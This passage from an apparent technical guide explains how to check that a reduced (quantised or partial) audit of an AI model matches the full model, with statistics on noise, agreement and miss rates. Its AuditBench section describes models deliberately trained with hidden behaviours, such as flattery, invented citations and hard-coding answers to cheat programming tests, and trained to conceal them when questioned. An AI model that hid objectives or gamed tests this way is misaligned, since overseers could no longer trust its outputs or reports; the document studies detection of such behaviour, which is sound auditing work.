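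A dictionary may describe only a small part of each image. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) links image encoders to the SAE features of language models, and reports an average of about five active features per image for CLIP and nine for DINOv2. So few features will leave out much of a busy photograph.

### The three parts of an image-text model

An image-text model that answers questions about pictures usually has three parts. The encoder turns the image into patch vectors, the connector converts these into vectors of the language model's width, and the language model processes them along with the question. An auditor should record the precision of each part separately.

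Developers typically quantise only the language model, according to *Towards Understanding Best Practices for Quantization of Vision-Language Models* (Das, La and colleagues, 2026). This makes sense for memory, since the image encoder can be a small part of the whole model. In LLaVA 1.5 7B, for example, it holds 4.3% of the parameters, about 0.6 GB at 16 bits, so rounding it to 4 bits would save less than half a gigabyte.

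Das and colleagues tried many combinations of precisions and estimated how much each part's precision affected the model's scores on questions about images. With GPTQ, the image encoder accounted for 21 to 28% of the effect in LLaVA, far more than its share of the parameters. With AWQ, it accounted for only about 6%. These percentages describe effects on task scores at the precisions tested, not changes in the activations.

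Other studies disagree about how much rounding harms the encoder. *MBQ* (2024) reports no significant loss from 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations, and even small gains on some tests. Kim and colleagues put 4-bit encoders into Qwen3-VL 8B, and with the RepQ-ViT version the model's score on one set of image questions fell from 59.0 to 37.8. Activation rounding is the most likely reason for the difference. *Bi-VLM* (2025) found that, at about 1 bit per weight, rounding the encoder of an 11-billion-parameter Llama model did as much harm as rounding its much larger language model, while rounding the connector did almost no harm.

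For the language model, the choice of quantiser matters most at very low precision. *SalQ-VLM* (2025) reports that at 3 bits, without separate step sizes for small groups of weights, AWQ largely broke the Qwen2-VL models, while GPTQ-type methods did much less damage. An auditor who needs to save memory should therefore keep the encoder and connector at their deployed precision and round only the language model, to the highest precision that fits in memory.

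### Image tokens in the language model

The language model treats each vector from the connector as a token, so images fill its key-value cache quickly. Suppose a developer attached an encoder with 14-pixel patches to the 70B example and passed on every patch. One 448-pixel image would add 1,024 tokens, which take 336 MB of cache. A video of 500 frames at 224 pixels would add 128,000 tokens, almost the model's entire context, and take 42 GB. A connector that merges each square of four patches into one token would cut these figures to a quarter.

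Recording the image inside the language model takes even more memory. The residual stream of the image's 1,024 tokens takes 1.3 GB across all 80 layers, more than ten times as much as recording the same image at all 40 layers of DINOv2 ViT-giant. The tensors saved for computing gradients would take about 27 GB unless the software recomputes them. It therefore makes sense to search for a property in the encoder first and record only a few layers of the language model.

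### What the encoder discards

An audit of the language model alone can't find information that never reaches the model. The language model receives only C(E(x)), where x is the image, E the encoder and C the connector. When two images give the same C(E(x)), no probe on the language model can distinguish them, however many layers the auditor records.

When an auditor tests whether a model reads the text on road signs, a probe in the language model can fail for several reasons. Resizing may have made the sign illegible, the encoder may have discarded the letters, or the connector may have blurred them by merging patches. The language model may also have received the text but not kept it in a form the probe can read. To tell these cases apart, the auditor can look at the processed image and then train the same probe on the encoder's middle and last layers, the connector's output and a few layers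 of the language model. Some connectors take their input from an encoder layer before the last, so the auditor should also check which vectors the connector receives.

The opposite mistake is to audit only the encoder. A probe may recover the sign's text perfectly from the encoder's activations even though the language model never uses it. To test whether it does, the auditor can change only the sign's text in the photograph, run the model on both versions, and copy the connector's output for the sign's patches from one run into the other. If the answer changes to match the copied text, the language model uses that information. If it doesn't, the auditor should also copy the surrounding patches, because attention in the encoder may have spread information about the text to them.

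Both images need the same size and cropping so that their image patches line up. Patching inside the encoder takes little time: DINOv2 ViT-giant has 960 heads and 40 MLPs, and testing all 1,000 on one pair of 224-pixel images takes about six seconds. The language model takes up most of the time, because it has to run again each time the auditor measures a patch's effect on the final answer.

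## Testing whether the reduced audit represents the full model

An auditor who has saved memory in any of these ways still has to show that the full model would have given the same result. The most direct test runs both versions on a small shared set of inputs. It has four steps:

1. Measure the noise floor by running the full model twice under slightly different conditions.
2. Draw a paired sample, a set of inputs to run through both the reduced audit and the full model.
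3. Choose what to compare, from the outputs up to the audit's conclusion, and set a limit for each comparison before looking at any results.
4. Run the comparison, then accept the reduced result, correct it or go back to a milder reduction.

### The noise floor

A GPU rounds after every addition, so the total of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. On a computer, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* shows that in language models this order changes with the batch size, the number of texts the model processes together, because the software divides the sums among the GPU's cores differently. On a public server the batch size depends on how many other people are using it, so one user's results vary. The random order in which cores can finish is often blamed, but it is not the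 main cause, and repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times gave exactly the same numbers each time.

Running the same script twice gives a noise floor of zero. Duan compared a 16-bit model with itself on the same tokens and got an average feature correlation of 1.000000. This shows that the recording software adds no differences of its own, but not how much the model varies in normal use. To measure the noise floor, the auditor has to change something harmless, such as the batch size or the type or number of GPUs.

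*Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) measured this noise in activations. In the one model where the two effects could be separated, changing the batch size in bfloat16 moved the activations about as far as changing the precision did. The noise did not grow with depth and had no consistent direction. In all 224 comparisons below 32-bit precision, activations differed about as much between batch sizes 4 and 16 as between 4 and 8, so each batch size acts like a new random draw of the noise. The noise was largest in the directions where the activations vary most, and a probe may well use those directions.

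This helps separate noise from the effect of a reduction. If two runs of the full model typically differ by a distance e, and a run of the reduced version differs from a run of the full model by D, the part due to the reduction is roughly

√(D² − e²)

provided that the reduced version is about as noisy as the full model. With e = 1% of the activation's length and D = 3%, the reduction accounts for about 2.8%. Averaging several runs at different batch sizes shrinks the noise, but the error from rounded weights is the same in every run and remains.

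The noise is much larger in generated text, because one changed token changes everything after it. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on 12 set-ups that differed in GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. The models always chose the most likely token. In one example, that token was "know" in one run (49.75%, against 43.91% for "have") and "have" in another (46.65%, against 46.64% for "know"). One reasoning model's accuracy on AIME'24, a set of competition mathematics problems, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero at 32 bits. AIME'24 has only 30 problems, so each changed answer moves the score by 3.3 points. On the larger MATH500, the standard deviation was 1.04 points.

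An auditor should compare activations on fixed text, with identical token IDs in both versions of the model. If the comparison has to cover generation, the auditor can follow *Hidden Reliability Risks in Large Language Models* (2026), which compares layers only in the forward pass that produces the first new token, since later passes may process different text in each version.

The auditor should measure the noise floor using only set-ups that count as the full model, and deciding which ones do takes judgement. *DiFR* pools the results of several acceptable set-ups, such as different GPUs, and treats only differences outside the range of those results as suspicious. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, *DiFR* left out one widely used software library, which differed from the others about as much as rounding the key-value cache to 8 bits did. Including it would have raised the noise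 floor enough to hide a real reduction.

The noise also depends on the input. *Numerical Instability and Chaos* (2026) describes some inputs on which small perturbations die out and others on which rounding errors dominate the result. A noise floor measured on encyclopedia articles may be too low for jailbreak prompts, so the auditor should measure it on the audit's own inputs. Some servers can now avoid batch-size noise. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes routines that add numbers in the same order at any batch size. These routines make an audit easier to repeat, but the deployed model still varies with batch size if the provider does not use them.

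### The paired sample

The auditor draws the paired sample at random from the inputs of the main audit, so that it has the same mix of languages, lengths and topics. For 500 conversations of 2,000 tokens each, slow streaming takes about 23 minutes on the card from the earlier example. Renting a node that holds the full model is better if the comparison involves generated answers or thousands of patches.

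The sample has to be separate from the examples the auditor used to train the probe, choose the layer or adjust the threshold. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that reusing those examples makes the errors look smaller than they are and the confidence intervals too narrow. This is easy to overlook when the auditor uses pairs to correct a threshold in a quantised copy. The auditor needs different pairs to test the corrected threshold, and might set aside 200 for the correction and another 500 for the test.

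### Six levels of agreement

The comparisons below are ordered from the model's outputs to the audit's conclusion. Good agreement at one level does not guarantee good agreement at the next, and each measure can miss some differences. The auditor should calculate each measure's noise floor by applying the measure to two runs of the full model.

For outputs, the usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two versions' probabilities for the next token:

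KL = Σ p log(p / q)

where p is the full model's probability for a token, q is the reduced version's, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly. An average over many tokens can hide one important change. Suppose that at the token where a refusal would begin, the full model refuses with a probability of 99% and the copy with 1%. The divergence there is 4.5, but it adds only 0.0045 to the average of a 1,000-token conversation. The auditor should report the largest values as well as the average. Outputs can also stay close while features deteriorate, as perplexity did in Duan's tests.

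The cosine similarity between activations is often high for an uninteresting reason. Take two activations that share a mean vector of length 10 and differ from it by unrelated vectors of length 1. Their cosine is 100/101, or 0.99, although everything specific to the input is different. Subtracting the mean first avoids this. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares how two versions arrange a whole set of inputs, and it works even if their widths differ:

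CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

Each row of X and Y is one input's activation with the mean subtracted, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. If Y is a rotated copy of X, CKA is 1, but a probe fitted to X will usually fail on Y. Both measures mainly reflect the directions with the most variance, so a weak signal can disappear without lowering either much.

Probe scores and feature values are closer to what the auditor wants to know. If the reduced version shifts every score by the same amount, the correlation between the two versions' scores and the AUROC stay the same, but the false positive rate at a fixed threshold changes. For example, if a threshold flags 1% of harmless inputs in the full model and the scores roughly follow a bell curve, an upward shift of half a standard deviation raises that rate to 3.4%. Two versions with the same AUROC can also be wrong about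 different inputs, so the auditor should keep each input's score as well as the summary.

An explanation usually ranks heads, features or parts of an image by importance. Spearman's rank correlation compares two such rankings of n components:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ dᵢ² / (n(n² − 1))

where dᵢ is the difference between component i's two ranks. It gives equal weight to components that nobody will look at. The 70B example has 5,200 heads and MLPs. If the top ten swapped places with the next ten, ρ would still round to 1.000, even though the auditor would now report ten different components. Top-k overlap, the share of one version's top k components that are also in the other's, would be zero for k = 10. It has weaknesses of its own, since it ignores whether an effect is positive or negative, and it can fall merely because several components are nearly tied at the cutoff.

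To compare causal effects, the auditor makes the same patches in the reduced version and the full model, and checks whether each effect has the same sign and a similar size. The comparison should include some randomly chosen components, because patching only the shortlist from the reduced version would miss components that matter only in the full model. Even then, patching one component at a time can miss components that compensate for each other.

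The last comparison is between the two audits' verdicts, such as whether a prompt is a violation or whether the model has a hidden objective. Simple agreement is misleading when positive verdicts are rare. Two audits that each flag a random 5% of prompts agree on 90.5% of them. A more informative measure is the share of the full audit's positive verdicts that the reduced audit also reaches.

Verdicts can also vary between identical runs, especially if a language model gives them. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models used as judges sometimes reversed their own earlier verdicts even at temperature 0, which should remove randomness. GPT-4o-mini did so 2.8% of the time and GPT-4.1-mini 7.9%. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) therefore counts only flips above the judge's own rate on identical reruns. Doubling the reruns from three to six changed the estimated rate by at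 most 0.4 points, so three are probably enough for an overall figure. If an AI agent carries out the audit, the auditor should repeat the whole investigation several times with each version. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 agent runs and found that success rates varied between identical experiments even at temperature 0.

### Setting the limits

With this many measures, almost any reduction will pass at least one. The auditor should therefore choose the main comparison and its limit before seeing the results. The limit depends on the claim, but it should not require closer agreement than two runs of the full model have with each other. The limits in the table are only examples.

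| Claim | Main comparison | Example of a limit |
|---|---|---|
| Present | AUROC of the probe on full-model activations | The whole 95% interval lies above the controls |
| Absent | Share of known cases that the reduced audit finds | At least 90%, at the lower end of the 95% interval |
| Rate | Difference between the two rates at a fixed threshold | The whole 95% interval lies within 1 percentage point of zero |
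| Location | Layer or component with the strongest effect | The two versions differ by no more than the gap between recorded layers |
| Cause | Effects of the same patches | Same sign, and at least half the claimed size in the full model |

For a rate, the whole interval for the difference must lie within the limit. A small sample fails this test because it gives a wide interval. Requiring only that the difference be "not statistically significant" would reward small samples, since a sample of 20 pairs would rarely show a significant difference between any two versions.

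*Audit at the Precision You Deploy* gives a useful example of a fixed criterion. Masud and Shefa described quantisation as amplifying the panda preference only if, for both students, it raised the net strength to at least 1.15 times its 16-bit value and the corresponding log-probability gap to at least 1.10 times its 16-bit value. They required the second measure because the two can disagree when the controls' probability is very small.

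### Correcting a rate

If the reduced audit fails the limit for a rate, the auditor can often use the paired sample to correct it. Suppose the auditor has reduced results for N inputs and both results for another n. For each input, let f be the reduced result and y the full one, each 1 if the audit flags the input and 0 if it doesn't. The corrected estimate is

corrected rate = (mean of f over the N inputs) + (mean of y − f over the n pairs)

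On average, the first term equals the reduced audit's true rate and the second equals the true difference between the two versions. Their sum is therefore the full model's rate on average, however inaccurate the reduced audit is. The two terms come from separate samples, so their variances add:

variance = Var(f) / N + Var(y − f) / n

The 95% interval extends 1.96 times the square root of this variance in each direction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed this approach in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) to combine many machine-learning predictions with a few trusted measurements. Here the reduced audit's results serve as the predictions. For a mean, the estimate is an old one that survey statisticians call the difference estimator. The paper extended the idea to medians, other quantiles and regression coefficients.

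In an invented example, a reduced audit flags 4.0% of 50,000 prompts. The auditor then runs 500 further prompts through both versions.

| | Full model flags | Full model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced audit flags | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Reduced audit does not flag | 9 | 471 | 480 |
| Total | 26 | 474 | 500 |

The full model flags nine prompts that the reduced audit misses, and the reduced audit flags three that the full model does not. The mean difference is (9 − 3)/500 = 1.2 points, so the corrected rate is 5.2%. For the variance, y − f is 1 for nine prompts, −1 for three and 0 for the rest:

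Var(y − f) = 12/500 − 0.012² = 0.0239

Var(f) = 0.04 × 0.96 = 0.0384

variance = 0.0384/50,000 + 0.0239/500 = 0.0000485

The square root is 0.0070, which gives a 95% interval of about 3.8 to 6.6%. The 500 full-model results alone would also give an estimate of 5.2%, but with a wider interval of 3.3 to 7.1%. The two estimates agree because the reduced audit happens to flag 4.0% of both samples. Without the reduced audit, the auditor would need about 1,000 full-model runs instead of 500 to match the width of the corrected interval.

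The uncorrected rate of 4.0% has an interval of only 3.8 to 4.2%, which looks much more precise but leaves out the error of the reduced audit. The auditor should keep the correction even though the difference of 1.2 points is not statistically significant. The interval for that difference runs from −0.2 to 2.6 points, so the pairs are compatible with no difference, but also with a reduced audit that misses a third or more of the true rate.

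The correction applies to the rate, not to single prompts. The reduced audit caught only 17 of the 26 prompts that the full model flagged, or 65%, with a 95% interval of about 46 to 81%. The two versions still agreed on 97.6% of all prompts, which again shows that simple agreement is a poor measure for rare verdicts. If two runs of the full model disagreed on two of the 500 prompts, noise would explain only a small part of the 12 disagreements between the full and reduced versions.

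When flags are rare, the correction narrows the interval only if the copy and the full model disagree on fewer prompts than the full model flags, here 12 against 26. If a poor copy disagreed on 40 prompts, the auditor would do better to ignore it and use the full-model results alone. *PPI++* (2023) multiplies the reduced results by a weight calculated from the data, so the auditor doesn't have to choose. A weight of 0 uses only the full-model results, and a weight of 1 gives the estimate above. In the example the best weight is about 0.8, but it reduces the margin only from 1.36 to 1.33 points.

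The variance formula also gives the number of pairs the auditor needs. With the same disagreement, a margin of 1 point requires about 940 pairs, and a margin of half a point requires about 4,200. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) provides formulas for planning such studies and warns that treating predictions as trusted measurements makes the planned sample too small.

### Bounding missed cases

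For a claim of absence, the important number is how often the reduced audit misses something that the full audit would find. Finding no misses in the paired sample does not mean that the true rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing none in n independent pairs is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for m gives

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

which statisticians call the rule of three. With no misses in 300 pairs, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%.

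This 1% is a share of all prompts, so the reduced audit could still miss a much larger share of the prompts that the full model flags. Suppose the full model flags three of the 300 prompts and the reduced audit catches all three. The same calculation with n = 3 shows only that the reduced audit misses less than 63% of flagged prompts. To show that it misses less than 10%, the auditor needs 29 flagged prompts without a miss, and to show that it misses less than 1%, about 300.

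The bound also applies only to the population the auditor sampled. A bound from 300 English chat prompts doesn't cover long coding sessions or a trigger phrase that none of the prompts contains. The prompts have to be independent as well. If they are 30 variations on each of ten templates, the bound may be closer to 30% than to 1%.

A random sample of a few hundred prompts will almost never contain a rare behaviour, so the auditor needs an enriched sample, with many more cases of the behaviour than ordinary use would produce. Cases can come from keyword filters, reports of past incidents, prompts written to provoke the behaviour, or models with a planted version of it. They should not come only from prompts that the reduced audit flags, because the auditor would then find false alarms but no misses.

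Prompts that score just below the threshold are a good place to look. Suppose the auditor in the example divides the 50,000 prompts into three groups and chooses 500 of them for the full model as follows:

| Group | Prompts | Chosen | Full model flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the reduced audit | 2,000 | 100 | 85% |
| Just below the threshold | 3,000 | 200 | 25% |
| All others | 45,000 | 200 | 0.33% |

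Weighting each percentage by the size of its group gives 1,700 + 750 + 150 = 2,600 prompts, or 5.2% as before. The margin falls from 1.4 points to about 0.9, and the auditor has about 50 missed cases to study instead of nine. This works because the reduced audit's scores still roughly indicate where the missed cases are. It would not help if the reduction had completely removed a behaviour's signal.

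### Positive controls

Without a list of real cases, the auditor can test the audit on models with planted behaviours. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides 56 such models, all made from Llama 3.3 70B, the same size as the example model. Smaller versions based on Qwen 3 14B are also available. The 14 behaviours include flattery, inventing citations about AI safety, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic.

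Sheshadri and colleagues trained each behaviour into some models using conversations that demonstrated it, and into others using 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess when questioned, using either examples of good concealment alone or a method called KTO, which also penalised confessions. The 14 behaviours and four combinations of training methods give the 56 models.

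An AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run with ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tools were behavioural and used a helper model to write many varied prompts. With the most successful of these, the agent succeeded in 58.0% of runs.

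Tools that used the model's internals helped less. On the document-trained models with the simpler concealment training, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding models trained on conversations they made almost no difference, and on the KTO models they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. There were exceptions, such as one model sceptical of AI regulation, where an SAE raised successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16.

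The agent sometimes failed to use evidence that a tool had found. One model cheated on programming tests by hard-coding the answers. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating.

The benchmark compares tools, not full and reduced versions of a model, so the auditor has to add that comparison by running the same tools on, for example, the 16-bit models and 8-bit copies. The results can mean four different things:

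- If both audits find the behaviour, the reduction has passed this test.
- If only the full audit finds it, the reduction is probably at fault, and the auditor can go through the lower levels of agreement to see where the signal disappears.
- If both miss it, the method itself is too weak, and the test shows nothing about the reduction.
- If only the reduced audit finds it, chance is the likeliest explanation, and more runs should settle the matter.

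Because the agent can also chat with the model, its final success rate is a poor measure of how much a reduction damages the internal tools. SAEs gave little benefit over the whole benchmark, so breaking them completely would hardly change that rate. To test a reduction, the auditor should compare what each tool returns on the full and reduced models, and run the agent without chat if its verdict is meant to rely on the internals.

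Small differences in success rates also take many runs to confirm. With 14 models and 16 runs on each, a 7-point drop from 47% to 40% has a margin of error of about 9 points, and more if runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together.

Sheshadri and colleagues trained the planted behaviours as adapters, small sets of extra weights that they later added to the model. If the auditor rounds only the original model, the adapter that carries the planted behaviour stays at 16 bits and the test is too easy. It is better to merge the adapter into the model before quantising it, as Masud and Shefa did. Auditing control models trained on neutral data, along with the unmodified Llama 3.3 70B, shows how often an audit reports a hidden behaviour that nobody planted.

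Sheshadri and colleagues caution that planted behaviours may be easier to find than natural ones, because narrow fine-tuning leaves readable traces in the activations. Missing planted behaviours that the full audit finds is strong evidence against a reduced audit, but finding them all is weaker evidence for it. The success rate on planted behaviours is better treated as an upper limit on the rate for natural behaviours.

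### When no full-model run is possible

With streaming, an auditor who has the full weights can nearly always run the full model on a few hundred prompts. Auditors who never get the full weights, for example because the developer shares only a 4-bit file, can still compare several reductions with one another.

If two reduced copies disagree, at least one of them must differ from the full model, but if they agree, both may have lost the same thing. Duan compared rounding to 6 bits with pruning that had a similar effect on perplexity. On Gemma 2 2B, 48.7% of the features failed to survive rounding and 61.4% failed to survive pruning. If the two methods had damaged features independently, about 37% of the features that failed under at least one method would have failed under both. The actual figure was 79%, so almost every feature that failed under rounding also failed under pruning. In Pythia-70M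 the figure was 86%, compared with an expected 24%. An auditor who searched both copies for one of these features and found it in neither would have learned little more than from searching one copy.

The same problem affects miss rates. When two reduced audits each miss 35% of cases, about 12% of cases are missed by both if their errors are independent, but 35% are if their errors are identical. Different kinds of reduction are more likely to miss different cases. If the 16-bit weights are available, an auditor could combine an 8-bit copy of the whole model with a 16-bit run of only its first 20 layers, which is exact for those layers.

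Another approach is to measure at several precisions and extend the trend to 16 bits. If the error in a measurement M grows in proportion to the rounding step, the 7-bit copy has about twice the error of the 8-bit one, and

M(16 bits) ≈ 2 × M(8 bits) − M(7 bits)

Duan's results allow a test of the formula, because the 16-bit values are known. The formula is fairly accurate for the average correlation of features with the 16-bit model, giving 0.989 for Gemma and 1.005 for Pythia, where the true value is 1. It fails for Gemma's perplexity, overestimating the 16-bit value by 10.9%. The measured perplexity was 2.6% above the 16-bit value at 8 bits and 5.6% below it at 7 bits.

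Testing at a third precision can expose such failures. If the errors are proportional to the quantiser's step size, the change from 7 to 6 bits should be twice the change from 8 to 7. Gemma's perplexity fell by 8.3 points from one precision to the next, then rose by 9.6, so the auditor would have known not to trust the trend. But even a smooth trend describes only the quantiser that produced it. In Masud and Shefa's tests, two 4-bit quantisers moved the same preference in opposite directions, while the 8-bit copy stayed close to the 16-bit model.

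Trends across layer counts have a similar weakness, because recordings of 5, 10 and 20 layers can all miss the same narrow range of layers. Without a full-model run, an auditor can report that the result was stable across the reductions tested, and should name those reductions, but cannot give an error rate for the full model.

### Reporting checklist

A reader needs the following information to judge a reduced audit:

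- **Claim:** what the auditor claims, and whether it concerns presence, absence, a rate, a location or a cause.
- **Full model:** the exact file, its precision and quantiser, and how the auditor knows that it is the deployed version.
- **Reduction:** every change to the weights, activations, cache, layers, tokens and inputs, including any example text that the quantiser used.
- **Set-up:** software versions, GPU types, the number of GPUs and the batch sizes.
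- **Noise floor:** what differed between the full-model runs, and the resulting difference for each measure in the report.
- **Paired sample:** its size, how the auditor drew it, any sampling weights, and confirmation that it was separate from the data used for training and tuning.
- **Limits:** the main comparison, its limit and the date on which the auditor fixed them.
- **Agreement:** the results at every level tested, including those that failed.
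- **Counts:** for yes-or-no results, all four numbers in the table of pairs, since a difference between two rates does not reveal how many verdicts changed.
- **Rates:** the reduced rate, the corrected rate and the 95% interval of the corrected one.
- **Missed cases:** the number of known cases tested, the number missed, the upper limit on the miss rate and the population it covers.
- **Controls:** the planted behaviours and neutral models tested, with the results of both the full and the reduced audit.
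- **Missing comparisons:** which parts of the audit the auditor never ran on the full model, and why.
- **Data:** where another auditor can find the prompts, the token IDs and the scores for each pair.
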